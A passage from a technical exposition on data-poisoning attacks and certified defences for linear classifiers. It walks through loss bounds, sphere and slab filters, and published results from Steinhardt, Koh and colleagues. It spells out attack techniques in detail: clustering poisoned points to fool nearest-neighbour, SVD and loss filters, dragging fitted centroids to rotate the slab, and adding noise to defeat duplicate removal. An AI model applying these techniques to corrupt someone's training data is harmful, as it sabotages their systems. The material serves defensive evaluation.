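3. Compute U(θ) from that point and the clean data. If it is lower than U*, make it the new U*.
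4. Compute the gradient g, which is the average gradient of the loss on the clean points plus ε times the gradient on the new point. For the hinge loss, a point contributes −yx if its margin is below 1 and nothing if its margin is above 1.
5. Subtract g from z.
6. If ‖z‖/ρ is larger than c, raise c to that value. This keeps the norm of the next θ within ρ.
7. Set θ = z/c and return to line 2, until the attack has εn points.

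The procedure outputs the certified bound U* and the candidate attack. It alternates between adding the most damaging point for the current model to the attack and adjusting the model in response.

The table below shows the ten steps for the one-feature example with ρ = 1 and η = 0.25. At θ = 0 every feasible point has the same loss, and we assume the tie goes to the point at −1 with label +1.

| Step | θ | Clean loss | Worst feasible loss | U(θ) |
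|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 1.475 | 0.1975 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.775 | 0 | 1.775 | 0.1775 |

The second update overshoots the best weight, 0.5, and θ then moves back by 0.025 at each step. After ten steps, U* is 0.1775, which is a valid ceiling but not the lowest one. The candidate attack at that point is ten copies of the point at −1, which is already the best possible attack on the training loss. The defender can continue past εn steps to lower the ceiling, and in this example U* reaches 0.15 at step 21.

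### How close the ceiling is to M

The candidate attack makes it possible to measure how much the reversal of play has cost. Let A be the training loss, per clean point, after the defender retrains on the clean data and the candidate attack together. Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper states that

A ≤ M ≤ U* and U* − A ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn).

A cannot be larger than M, because M is the highest minimum training loss that any attack can force, and A is the minimum training loss under one particular attack. This holds even though the algorithm produces its attack from intermediate models that may be far from optimal. A reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues doubted that A ≤ M because of those intermediate models, but withdrew the objection after the authors replied. The defender has to retrain to obtain A, because the last θ in the algorithm generally does not minimize the training loss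 under the finished attack.

The other half of the proposition relies on regret, a concept from online learning, where a learner picks a θ in each round before finding out which loss function applies. Regret is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single θ chosen with hindsight.

Let θ_t be the model at the start of step t and (x_t, y_t) the worst feasible point for it. Define the loss function of round t as

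f_t(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t).

Since (x_t, y_t) is the worst point for θ_t, the learner's loss in that round, f_t(θ_t), is exactly U(θ_t). Over T rounds, the average regret is therefore

(average of U(θ_t)) − min over θ of [(1/n) L(θ; D_c) + (ε/T) × the sum of ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t)].

Now set T = εn. Then ε/T = 1/n, and the expression after the minus sign becomes the minimum over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p), where D_p is the candidate attack. This is A. The average of the U(θ_t) is at least U*, since U* is the lowest of them. Hence U* − A is at most the average regret, which proves the proposition. (The published statement takes U* over models one step later than Algorithm 1 does. The proof needs the same models as the algorithm.)

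A learner with low average regret thus yields both a tight ceiling and a nearly optimal attack on the training loss. For Algorithm 1, Steinhardt and colleagues state without proof that

Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2η) + the sum over t of ‖g_t‖²/(2c_t).

The divisor never falls below 1/η, so with η proportional to 1/√T the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. If the norm limit keeps raising c, the regret shrinks faster, roughly as log(T)/T. Either way, the guarantee is weak when the attacker has few points. A 3% budget gives 54 steps on Dogfish and 390 on MNIST-1-7.

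A defender can compute both U* and A, though, and so does not have to rely on the theoretical rate. In the one-feature example, the average of the ten ceilings is 0.279 and A is 0.15, so by the proposition, the gap is at most 0.129. The actual gap is 0.0275.

If U* and A are close, more computation will not lower the upper bound by much. If they are far apart, the algorithm may need more steps, or the software may have failed to turn the worst points into valid inputs. The gap between U* and A does not measure how much of the training loss falls on clean points. In the example, the gap closes completely at step 21 while the clean loss is still zero. Koh and colleagues later modified the attack to discard the points from an initial burn-in period, when the model is still far from its final parameters.

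### What the defender has to supply

Computing the bound requires clean data, which a defender who fears poisoning does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore stress that the bound is for assessing defenses at the design stage and does not guarantee the performance of a deployed system. Someone building a filter for an image classifier could compute bounds on several known image data sets and gain some confidence in the design, but would have to judge whether the results carry over to the data set in use, because no theorem shows that they do.

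Part of the argument still applies to a deployed system. Whatever attack took place, the clean training loss is at most (1 + ε) times the average loss on the combined training set, and a defender can measure that average without knowing which points are poisoned. In the one-feature example, the average over all 110 points is 0.136, and multiplying by 1.1 gives back 0.15. This bound covers only the attack that happened and the clean points that survived the filter, and it depends on an assumed ε.

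The defender also has to assume a value of ε at the design stage, and the bound is guaranteed only if the attacker adds no more than that fraction of poisoned data. Because ε is relative to the clean data, a defender who suspects that 10% of the combined set is poisoned should use 0.111. Testing several budgets takes little computation, because the θ found for one ε gives a valid ceiling for every other. Only the multiplier of the worst feasible loss changes. In the example, θ = 0.5 gives a ceiling of 1.5ε, so doubling the budget to 0.2 raises the ceiling to 0.3. Running the algorithm again for the new budget might lower it.

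For online learning, Wang and colleagues proved that if a fixed sphere filter has a small enough radius, there are some target weights that an attacker can't reach, no matter how many poisoned points they use. This result rules out particular models but does not bound the loss.

The bound limits only the average loss, so it does not guarantee that the prediction for any particular e-mail will stay the same.

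*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) classes the 2017 certificate among those that cover only static attackers, who poison a data set once, before training starts. The 2025 paper considers an attacker who watches the model as it learns and chooses each new poisoned point in response.

Watching the model gives the attacker no advantage against a defender who retrains from scratch each time, because M is a maximum over every possible set of εn feasible points. This holds as long as the poisoned share stays within the budget at every retraining, a condition that may fail early on, when a system has little clean data. The argument doesn't cover a learner that adjusts its weights one example at a time, because such a learner may never reach the minimum that M assumes and the order of the examples affects the result. For these learners, Bose and colleagues bound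 the long-run average harm. Their proof also uses duality. An auxiliary function of the weights plays the role that θ plays in U(θ), and every choice of that function gives a valid upper bound. So far they have shown how to compute the bound efficiently for mean estimation and linear classifiers.

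## What the bounds showed with true and with poisoned centroids

Steinhardt and colleagues ran Algorithm 1 on all four data sets with an oracle filter, which uses the true class centroids. They then ran it on the two image data sets with a fitted filter, whose centroids the poisoned points can move. With the oracle filter, no attack they tried raised the error on the image data above 4%, even with 30% poison. An attack with the same amount of poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40% when they used the fitted filter.

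### Digits and photographs behind an oracle filter

On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, U* was below 0.1 at ε = 0.3, which lets the attacker add 3,902 images to MNIST-1-7 or 540 to Dogfish. These bounds also limit the error to 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, compared with about 1% on both without poison. Both bounds depend on the approximations described in the previous section.

Except at small budgets, the model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so nearly all of the training loss came from clean points and the clean loss was close to U*. In the one-feature example with a bound of 0.15, by contrast, the learner ignored the poison and the clean loss stayed at zero. At large budgets, the gap between the 4% error and the ceilings comes mostly from the difference between loss and error, since a correctly classified point inside the margin still adds to the loss. At small budgets, the ceiling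 also includes loss from poisoned points that the model doesn't fit, so it overstates the harm more.

The attack on MNIST-1-7 could place points anywhere in the feasible set, but it put most of them near a single spot on the boundary of the negative class. This is roughly what one would expect from the algorithm, because the worst point hardly moves once θ settles.

Steinhardt and colleagues' attack consistently did more damage than the two simpler attacks they compared it with. One of these, the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu, seems to have become stuck in local minima, where no small move helps the attacker even though a distant location would do much more damage. Mei and Zhu's paper describes the attacker's cost as convex, which would rule this out, but they told Steinhardt and colleagues that this description is incorrect.

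The other baseline copies clean points, flips their labels and keeps the copies that pass the filter. If the slab threshold s is less than D²/2, where D is the distance between the centroids, a positive point relabelled as negative passes only if it lies on the negative side of the midpoint between them. Well-separated classes contain few such points, so the slab removes most of the copies. The remaining copies need not lie near the edge of the feasible set, where the optimised attack puts its points.

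Results for unfiltered models suggest that much of this resistance comes from the filter. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied linear models with no filter, where an attacker may add any valid input. With a 3% poisoning budget, the 2017 method gives upper bounds of 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish. The oracle filter's upper bounds of 7% and 10% are much lower, although they allow for ten times as much poison.

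The attacks that Suya and colleagues ran suggest a smaller benefit from the filter. The best of them raised the error by less than 4 points on MNIST-1-7 and by about 9 on Dogfish. MNIST-1-7 is evidently hard to poison at 3% even without a filter, and either its upper bound without the filter is very loose or the known attacks are much weaker than the best possible one. On Dogfish, the filter probably accounts for more of the protection.

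Suya and colleagues also criticise earlier evaluations, including the 2017 one, for generating invalid poisoned points. The optimiser ignored the pixel limits on MNIST-1-7, so an attacker restricted to valid pixel values might achieve less than the 2017 attack did. The upper bounds still hold.

### Word counts behind the same filter

On IMDB, adding 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 clean ones raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to pass the oracle filter. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the error by more percentage points than the poisoning budget. The IMDB attack is very effective by that standard, since it raised the error by 11 points with a 3% budget. The attacks on the filtered image data raised it by at most about 3 points with a 30% budget. The filters constrain the attacker far less on IMDB, which has many irrelevant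 words and poorly separated centroids.

The upper bounds on loss for Enron and IMDB were well above the loss the attacks achieved. Much of this gap probably comes from fractional word counts, which the bounds allow but a real attack cannot use.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the classifier gives equal weight to 1,000 rare words, all of which have centroid values close to zero, and suppose the sphere allows a squared distance of 10. A fractional point can contain each word 0.1 times. Its squared distance is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so it passes, and its counts add up to 100. A real review that contains ten of the words once each also has a squared distance of 10, but its counts add up to only 10. The fractional point therefore shifts the classifier's output ten times as far as the best real review that uses each word at most once. (Repeating a word only makes matters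 worse for the attacker, because the squared distance grows with the square of the count.)

The attack must use whole-number word counts, which makes it weaker than one with fractional counts. For Enron, Steinhardt and colleagues searched for good whole-number points with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that may not find the best one. IMDB was too large for Gurobi to solve even approximately, so they solved the fractional problem and randomly rounded the result to whole numbers.

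Random rounding usually turns a count of 0.1 into 1 with probability 0.1 and into 0 otherwise. This preserves the average effect on the classifier but increases the distance. In the example above, the rounded review contains about 100 of the words once each, and its squared distance rises from 10 to about 100, far outside the sphere. Koh and colleagues later dealt with this problem when they designed stronger attacks on text.

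Because of the gap, the worst-case loss on text could be higher than the attack achieved, but not lower, since a better attack might come closer to the upper bound. The 23% error on IMDB doesn't depend on the bound, because it was measured on a trained model. *Certified Defenses* therefore gives firm evidence that the filters fail on IMDB, but only a loose estimate of how badly they could fail.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) attributes the incompleteness of recent certificates for neural networks to their relaxations, and pursues exact certificates instead.

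A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2017 paper by Steinhardt and colleagues objected to the claim that an attacker can raise the error on IMDB from 12% to 23%. The attack targets a specific kind of model, loss and regularisation, and another model trained on the same data might resist it. This is a fair limit on the claim, but it offers little reassurance to a defender who has already chosen a linear SVM.

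### How poison moves a fitted filter

With a fitted filter, each poisoned point also changes the test that it must pass.

Take the simplest attack, with all the poisoned points at one location p and under one label. Let a be the ratio of poisoned to clean points in that class. If the two classes are equal in size and the attacker spends a 30% budget on one of them, a is 0.6. Write μ for the true centroid of the class and δ = p − μ for the displacement of the poison. The fitted centroid is then

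μ̂ = μ + (a/(1 + a)) δ,

and the poisoned points lie only δ/(1 + a) away from it. They pass a sphere of fixed radius r if ‖δ‖ ≤ (1 + a)r. At a = 0.6 the attacker can therefore go 1.6 times as far as before, and at a = 0.06 only 1.06 times.

The same limit holds when the poison is spread over several locations. If every poisoned point lies within r of the fitted centroid, their average does too, so the centroid has moved by at most ar. Every accepted point is therefore within r + ar of the true centroid.

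Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, had studied the same kind of drag on a detector that updates its centroid after each new example. The attacker's best strategy is to place each point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction the attacker wants the sphere to move. If the detector keeps all its data, each new point moves the centroid less than the last, and the total shift is about r ln(1 + a), or 0.47r at a = 0.6. Filtering all the points together at the end allows a slightly larger shift of 0.6r.

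Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker can move a detector's centroid much more easily if the detector drops old examples as new ones come in. The number of poisoned points needed then grows in proportion to the distance the centroid moves, whereas it grows exponentially if the detector keeps every example. Capping the attacker's share of the traffic puts a strict limit on how far the centroid can move. However, their detector has one centroid and no slab, and most of the problems with fitted filters come from the slab.

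Let ν be the centroid of the other class, which this attack leaves alone, and let Δ = μ − ν. With true centroids, the slab score of the poison is |δ·Δ|. With the fitted centroid it becomes

|δ·Δ + (a/(1 + a))‖δ‖²| / (1 + a).

A harmful point usually lies towards the other class, which makes δ·Δ negative. The new term is positive and grows with the displacement in every direction, including those perpendicular to Δ, which the true slab does not constrain. An attacker can therefore move the poison in those perpendicular directions until the two terms nearly cancel.

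For example, suppose the clean data consist of 50 points at each of the two centroids, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with r = 4.5, s = 3 and a = 0.6. The attacker has 30 points, all labelled +1. The table shows two places the attacker could put them.

| Location of the poison | Fitted +1 centroid | Distance from true centroid | Distance from fitted centroid | True slab score | Fitted slab score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
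| (−1, 4) | (0.25, 1.5) | 4.47 | 2.80 | 4 | 2.19 |
| (−6, 0) | (−1.625, 0) | 7 | 4.38 | 14 | 2.73 |

The points at (−1, 4) lie just inside the true sphere, but the true slab rejects them because their score of 4 exceeds 3. When they pull the positive centroid up and to the left, the line joining the centroids rotates by about 50 degrees, and so does the slab. Their score falls to 2.19 and they pass. If the classifier has no constant term, the smallest weights that fit all 130 points are (1, 0.5), so the decision boundary tilts by about 27 degrees. The classifier still labels both clean clusters correctly, but it would make errors on real data with enough spread in the second coordinate.

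The points at (−6, 0) do much more harm. They lie far beyond the other class, and both true filters reject them. But they pull the fitted positive centroid past the negative one, to a distance of only 0.625 from it. A fixed s gives a wider slab when the centroids are closer together, and here the slab extends 4.8 to either side. Both fitted filters accept the poison and every clean point. The 30 poisoned points then outweigh the 100 clean ones, since 30 × 6 is more than 100 × 1, and the trained classifier gets every clean point wrong. With the true filters, a positive point can go no farther left than −0.5, where 30 points have a combined pull of 15, compared with 100 for the clean points.

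A defender could divide the slab score by the distance between the fitted centroids, which fixes the slab's half-width at 1.5. The points at (−6, 0) would then fail, but those at (−1, 4) would still pass, with a scaled score of 1.12, because scaling does not correct the rotation.

Evading the slab by moving a poisoned point sideways gets much harder as the attacker's budget shrinks. Suppose the attacker wants a mislabelled point to be level with the other class's centroid and to have a fitted slab score of zero. By the formula above, the point has to move sideways by D/√a, and it stays within the fitted sphere only if D² ≤ a(1 + a)r². At a = 0.6, this is possible when the centroids are up to 0.98r apart. At a = 0.1, which corresponds to a 5% budget spent on one of two equal classes, they can be at most 0.33r apart. A loose slab gives the attacker more room, since the score only has to be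 below s.

None of this works if the defender computes the centroids from trusted examples.

### Bounding the loss when the filter can move

When the filter depends on the poison, repeating the single worst point is not always the attacker's best response to a given θ, because some points may be worth adding only for their effect on the centroids. So the attacker must choose all εn points together.

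Steinhardt and colleagues make the problem smaller by describing an attack as a distribution π, a set of locations with weights that add up to 1. They allow any weights, including ones that do not correspond to a whole number of points. The new ceiling is

Ũ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε × max over π of the average hinge loss under π,

where every location in π must pass the filter that π itself produces. Allowing extra attacks can only raise the maximum, so for each θ this is still at least the minimax loss M, provided that someone finds the true maximum.

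Four locations are enough. If π contains two positive points that both have nonzero hinge loss at the given θ, one point at their weighted average, with their combined weight, can replace them. The fitted centroid doesn't change, so neither does the filter. The new point passes the filter because the sphere and the slab are convex, and the average loss stays the same because the hinge loss is linear in x wherever it is above zero. Any two positive points with zero loss can be merged in the same way, and the same holds for the negative class. Each class therefore needs at most one point with nonzero loss and one with zero loss. The zero-loss points can still help the attacker by shifting the centroid so that the filter accepts nonzero-loss points it would otherwise reject.

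The next step removes the dependence on the number of features. For fixed weights, each fitted centroid is a weighted average of the clean centroid and two of the attack points. When multiplied out, the sphere and slab conditions involve only inner products among seven vectors: the four attack points, the two clean centroids and θ. The optimiser can therefore search over the 7 × 7 table of these inner products instead of over points with 784 or 2,048 coordinates. The table has 28 distinct entries. Six are already known because they involve only the clean centroids and θ, and the other 22 are free.

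The squared distance from a point to a centroid, the slab scores and the loss are all linear in these entries, even though the squared distance is quadratic in the coordinates. The table must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that its entries are the inner products of some real vectors. Maximising a linear function under linear constraints and this condition is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves efficiently. One can recover actual attack points from the solution as long as the data have enough features to leave room for four more directions, which both image data sets easily do.

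The method cannot require word counts to be non-negative whole numbers, because inner products don't determine individual coordinates. Steinhardt and colleagues applied it only to the two image data sets.

If the attack weights add up to 1, the formula for the fitted centroid in the paper's appendix is missing a factor of ε in front of them. Implemented as printed, the formula gives the attacker as many points as the clean data set.

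Solving the semidefinite program requires fixing the four weights first. Three numbers determine them, since they add up to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues sampled many combinations at random, solved the program for each and kept the highest loss. This sampled maximum can be lower than the true maximum, so an attacker might find weights that the sampling missed and cause a training loss above the reported ceiling.

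More samples reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. A regular grid in steps of 0.05 contains 1,771 combinations of weights, each requiring a separate program to be solved, and the defender must repeat the search at every step of Algorithm 1. A sensible check is to add samples until the highest loss stops rising, though this doesn't prove that no higher loss exists.

Duality fails too, so the ceiling and the candidate attack need not approach each other. The proof of Proposition 1 combines the points from all the steps into one attack, and with a fitted filter that attack may not pass even if the points from each step pass on their own. With only the sphere from the example, thirty points 7 units above the positive centroid pass because they pull it towards themselves, and thirty points 7 units below it pass for the same reason. But fifteen above and fifteen below leave the centroid where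 it was, so the filter rejects all thirty.

To get around this, Steinhardt and colleagues build a separate candidate attack from the distribution found at each step and keep the best one. The result is a real attack, and its training loss is still a lower bound on M, but there is no proof that it is close to the best possible attack.

Another weakness is that M is calculated as if the defender trains on all the clean points, but with a fitted filter the attacker has some influence over whether that happens. At a = 0.6 the centroid can move by 0.6r. With many features, most clean points lie in directions nearly perpendicular to this shift from their original centroid, so a point that was at distance t ends up about √(t² + 0.36r²) away. Any such point that started more than 0.8r from its centroid now falls outside the sphere. The attacker may therefore get the filter to remove a good part of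 the clean class, and the ceiling doesn't include the harm from losing those points.

The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted the IMDB claim also warned against concluding that a model is robust because an attack on it failed. The upper bound on loss addresses this concern fairly well for a fixed filter, but only partly for a fitted one.

### What 30% poison did to the fitted filter

At ε = 0.3, the attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The test loss on MNIST-1-7 was about 0.7, more than ten times the loss with the oracle filter. Another version of the paper gives an error of 37% on MNIST-1-7 and a rise of 32 points on Dogfish, so the Dogfish figure is less certain. In both versions, the fitted filter fails badly on both data sets.

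The attack on MNIST-1-7 resembles the one at (−6, 0) and (−1, 4) combined. It puts almost all its weight on a single location, which shifts the fitted centroid and rotates the slab. The poison can then lie far on the other side of the opposite class's centroid.

These results are consistent with the certified 7%, which applies to a defender with true centroids. Both defenders use the same kinds of filter on the same images and face the same number of poisoned points. They differ only in whether they use true or poisoned centroids, and at this budget that difference accounts for more than 30 percentage points of error.

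Smaller budgets were much less dangerous. For ε up to 0.05, the training loss on MNIST-1-7 was at most 0.12 (0.13 in the other version), and Steinhardt and colleagues regard both image data sets as certifiably resilient in this range. That conclusion is plausible because the attacker's ability to rotate the slab shrinks quickly as ε falls, but it rests on the sampled maximum and deserves less confidence than the oracle ceilings. A defender who is sure that less than 5% of the data is poisoned could probably use a fitted filter on data like MNIST-1-7. Otherwise, the defender has a strong reason to collect trusted examples for the centroids.

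The damage is also easy to miss in testing. In 2018, Koh and colleagues ran a gradient attack on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3 against fitted filters. The attack added only 1.1 percentage points of error when it treated the filter as fixed, but 7.5 points when it recomputed the filter as the poisoned points moved. The semidefinite attack of 2017 had added 39 points.

The 2018 filters were looser than those of 2017, which should have helped the gradient attack, so the thresholds probably don't explain why it achieved so much less. A more likely reason is that a gradient attack improves its points in small steps. Moving one point a short way hardly shifts the centroid, and the large gains come only when hundreds or thousands of points move together to a place the original filter would have rejected. The semidefinite program can find such a place directly because it chooses the locations and their effect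 on the filter at the same time.

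## Placing poisoned points where the filters accept them

A low upper bound on the loss is enough to show that a fixed filter is safe, but a high one, like those for Enron and IMDB, doesn't show how much damage a real attack would do. To find out, a defender has to run a strong attack against the filter, because a weak one would make the filter look safer than it is.

The test starts from a clean data set, a filter with feasible set F and a budget ε. The attacker looks for εn poisoned points D_p, all inside F, that

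maximise the test loss of θ̂, where θ̂ minimises the training loss on D_c ∪ D_p.

The defender then adds these points to the clean data, runs the real filter, trains as usual and measures the test error. The worst-case test error is at least this high, since an attacker could add the same points.

Koh and colleagues wanted a single attack that would get past five filters. A defender who has already chosen one filter should apply only that filter's limits when searching for an attack, because extra restrictions can only weaken the attack.

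### Why the search is hard

Testing each candidate attack requires training a new model, and the loss can also stay flat or jump suddenly as the poisoned points move. In the one-feature data set, with 50 points at +2 and 50 at −2, suppose the attacker places ten points at −r with label +1. The clean loss is zero until r reaches 20. Just beyond 20, the classifier flips and the loss jumps to 1.1, then slowly falls to 1.07 at r = 28. An attacker who starts at r = 3 and moves in whichever direction raises the loss will stay there, because the loss is flat around that point.

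With one feature, the attacker could try every value of r. Trying every combination is infeasible with 124 e-mails of 5,116 word counts each. Biggio and colleagues reported that their gradient search reliably found good local maxima, but these may not be the best attacks.

Finding the best attack and proving that it is the best remains difficult even for small problems. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) replaced the inner training problem with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero. The only non-convex parts of the reformulated problem were products of two unknowns, such as a model weight times a rescaled feature of a poisoned point. They used no filter and at most about 1,400 training points. A local search from five random starts took less than a second on average for seven of their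 eight data sets, but global optimality was still hard to certify after an hour of computing per case. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* gives exact answers, but only for small linear models.

Koh and colleagues therefore look for good attacks rather than optimal ones, and simplify the problem in two ways. Like Steinhardt and colleagues, they assume that the filter discards no clean points. They also have the attacker maximise the hinge loss instead of the test error, because the error has no useful gradient for a search to follow. They still measure the finished attacks using the real filter and the real test error.

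However, the search can miss harmful attacks, because the simplified problem ignores those that make the filter throw out useful clean data. The attack with the highest loss may also not cause the highest test error. When Costa and colleagues raised the poisoning budget from 5% to 20% on a spam data set, the clean training loss under attack rose from about 908 to 998, but the drop in test accuracy stayed at 26 to 27 percentage points. A defender should therefore measure the test error of several strong candidates and keep the worst result.

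### Holding the filter still

The poisoned points can move a fitted filter, so F depends on D_p. Koh and colleagues deal with this by alternating between the two:

1. Fit the filter to the clean data.
2. Find the most damaging points that this filter accepts.
3. Refit the filter to the clean data and the new points together.
4. Return to step 2 until the points stop changing.

Their pseudocode refits the filter to the poisoned points alone, which must be a mistake, since the defender in their setup fits it to all the data. The attack keeps improving as long as the points still pass after each refit.

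Refitting changes little at small budgets. By the bound in the previous section, the attacker can move a class centroid by at most ar, where r is the sphere's radius and a is the ratio of poisoned to clean points in that class. A 3% budget gives a = 0.06 if spent entirely on one of two equal classes, and a = 0.1 if spent entirely on Enron's smaller spam class. In both cases the centroid moves by at most a tenth of the radius, compared with six tenths in the example with a 30% budget.

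On Enron at ε = 3%, refitting raised the error by only a few percentage points. Koh and colleagues explain that refitting helps the attacker mainly by rotating the slab, so it can add no more error than the slab filter was preventing, which on Enron was also a few points. In most of their experiments, they fit the filter once, to the clean data. A defender who fears a much larger budget should keep steps 3 and 4, because at 30% the rotation of the slab ruins the filter.

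### Filters that a cluster can fool

The sphere and the slab are stable because they depend on the data only through the two centroids. The nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss filters are much more sensitive to a small group of points, so an attacker can exploit them by putting many poisoned points in the same place.

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. If six poisoned points share a location, the fifth nearest neighbour of each is at distance zero, no matter how far the group is from the rest of the data.

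The SVD filter keeps the directions in which the data have the largest total squared length. Suppose 124 poisoned points each extend a distance L in the same direction, one in which the clean data extend very little. Together they add 124L² to that direction's total, which may be enough for the filter to keep it. The filter would then reproduce the points well and give them low scores. If each point extended in a different direction, each direction would gain only L².

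In the earlier one-feature data set, a single point at −11 with label +1 leaves the weight at 0.5 and has a loss of 6.5, so the loss filter removes it. Twenty such points flip the classifier, which gives them zero loss and every clean point a loss of 1.18. Fitting a group of identical points lowers the total training loss more than fitting a lone point, because a model that fits one of them fits them all. An attacker cannot count on this effect, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, and two of their three attacks also limit the loss of the poisoned points directly.

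Clustering doesn't help against the sphere and slab filters, because each copy of a point gets the same scores as a single point would, apart from the effect of a small shift in the centroid. The attacker has to include these two filters as explicit constraints in the search, but can use clustering against the other three. Clustering also fails against a nearest-neighbour filter that measures distances only to trusted points, like the one Paudice and colleagues proposed, because the other copies don't count as neighbours.

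### Two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, for the usual linear classifiers, an attacker who clusters the poisoned points can do as much damage as one who spreads the same budget over the whole feasible set.

Their theorem covers a two-class SVM or logistic regression with L2 regularisation and a fixed feasible set. The feasible points of each class must form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of them is also feasible. If N poisoned points produce a model θ̂, the attacker can produce the same model with at most N points at two locations, one for each class. The number of copies at each location may be fractional.

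The proof begins with the condition for θ̂ to be optimal. The learner minimises (λ/2)‖θ‖² plus the sum of the losses on all training points. This function is strictly convex, so θ̂ is its unique minimum exactly when

λθ̂ + (sum of the clean gradients at θ̂) + (sum of the poisoned gradients at θ̂) = 0.

The poisoned points affect the model only through the last sum, which we call g, so any other set of poisoned points with the same g produces the same model.

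With the hinge loss, a point (x, y) has gradient −yx if its margin yθ̂·x is below 1, and zero if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the loss has a corner, and any vector −αyx with α between 0 and 1 can serve as the gradient. Let G be the set of all scaled gradients −αyx, where x is a feasible point for label y with a margin of at most 1, and α, between 0 and 1, represents a fraction of a copy of that point.

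G consists of one part for each label, and each part is convex. To check this for the positive label, mix −α₁x₁ and −α₂x₂ in proportions γ and 1 − γ. The result is −αx, where α = γα₁ + (1 − γ)α₂ and x is the average of x₁ and x₂ with weights γα₁/α and (1 − γ)α₂/α. This x is feasible because the feasible set is convex. Its margin is at most 1 because both original margins are, and α is at most 1 for the same reason. The mixture therefore lies in the same part of G. (If α is zero, the mixture is the zero vector, which also belongs to it.)

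The last step uses the Carathéodory number of a set, which is the smallest c for which every weighted average of points in the set is also a weighted average of at most c points in the set. For a union of two convex sets, c is at most 2, because the points from each convex set average to a single point in that set, and the overall average is a weighted average of those two points.

Since g/N is an average of vectors in G, it is also a weighted average of two of them, one from each part. These two vectors have weights γ₊ and γ₋ and scaling factors α₊ and α₋. The attacker places γ₊α₊N copies at the positive location and γ₋α₋N copies at the negative one. The gradients of these copies add up to g, and there are at most N copies because the weights add up to 1 and neither scaling factor exceeds 1. This proves the result for the SVM.

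For example, suppose θ̂ = (0.5, 0) and the attack includes three points with label +1, at (−1, 2), (−3, 0) and (4, 1). Their margins are −0.5, −1.5 and 2, so their gradients are (1, −2), (3, 0) and (0, 0), which add up to (4, −2). Two copies of (−2, 1) with label +1 give the same total gradient. The third point had no effect on training, so the attacker can omit it.

Logistic regression needs one more argument, because there the size of the gradient depends on the margin. A point with margin −v has gradient −w(v)yx, where w(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Take two points with the same label, in proportions γ and 1 − γ, and let T = γw(v₁) + (1 − γ)w(v₂) be their average weight. A single replacement points in the right direction if it lies at the average of x₁ and x₂ with weights p = γw(v₁)/T and 1 − p. It needs no more copies than the original points did if its own weight is at least T. The logarithm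 of w is concave, so

log w(pv₁ + (1 − p)v₂) ≥ p log w(v₁) + (1 − p) log w(v₂) = log T + p log(p/γ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − γ)).

The last two terms together are a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is never negative, so the replacement's weight is at least T. (The published proof has γ instead of 1 − γ in the final denominator.) For example, the attacker can replace two points with margins 0 and −2 by 1.77 copies of one point with margin −1.28.

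The same reasoning applies to other losses that are convex, increasing functions c(v) of the negative margin v, if the ratio c″/c′ never increases. For an SVM with k classes, Koh and colleagues show that k(k − 1) locations suffice, because a point's gradient also depends on which of the k − 1 wrong classes scores highest.

The theorem makes the search much smaller. An attacker who adds 124 separate points to the Enron data must choose 634,384 word counts. If the points share two locations, the attacker chooses only 10,232 word counts and how to divide the points between the locations.

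### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes a fixed feasible set, but a fitted filter moves when the attacker merges points. For an SVM behind a fitted sphere or slab with fixed thresholds, merging drops poisoned points with zero loss because they don't affect training. The attacker may have included those points to pull the centroid, so the fitted-filter bound allowed for four locations instead of two.

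For the other filters, Koh and colleagues give a plausible argument, but not a proof, that merging points tends to change the feasible set in the attacker's favour, because clustered points look more normal.

When the attack has hundreds of points, the attacker can round fractional numbers of copies to whole numbers with little effect. Rounding matters more in small or tightly specified problems. Costa and colleagues fix a whole number of poisoned points for each label, and they note that the theorem alone does not justify searching only two locations in their problem.

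The proof also keeps the regularisation strength constant when the number of points falls. In the experiments, the defender minimises the average loss plus a penalty, so having fewer points slightly weakens the penalty relative to the total loss. At ε = 3%, the difference is less than 3%.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) note in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker who uses only two distinct points still has to repeat them, so the budget cannot shrink towards zero. In the one-feature data set, ten copies of a point at −21 flip the classifier, but nine do not. Lu and colleagues also work out the budget below which no attack can reach a given model, which bears on which data sets a filter can protect.

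A defender could reduce the 124 e-mails to two by deleting repeated points, but the attacker can prevent this by adding a little random noise to each copy. For real-valued features, a change in the sixth decimal place defeats a test for exact duplicates and leaves the cluster practically as tight as before. The defender could delete near-duplicates instead, but would then have to decide how close two points must be to count as duplicates. Genuine spam often arrives in almost identical copies, so a strict rule would probably remove a lot of real data.

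### Whole-number word counts

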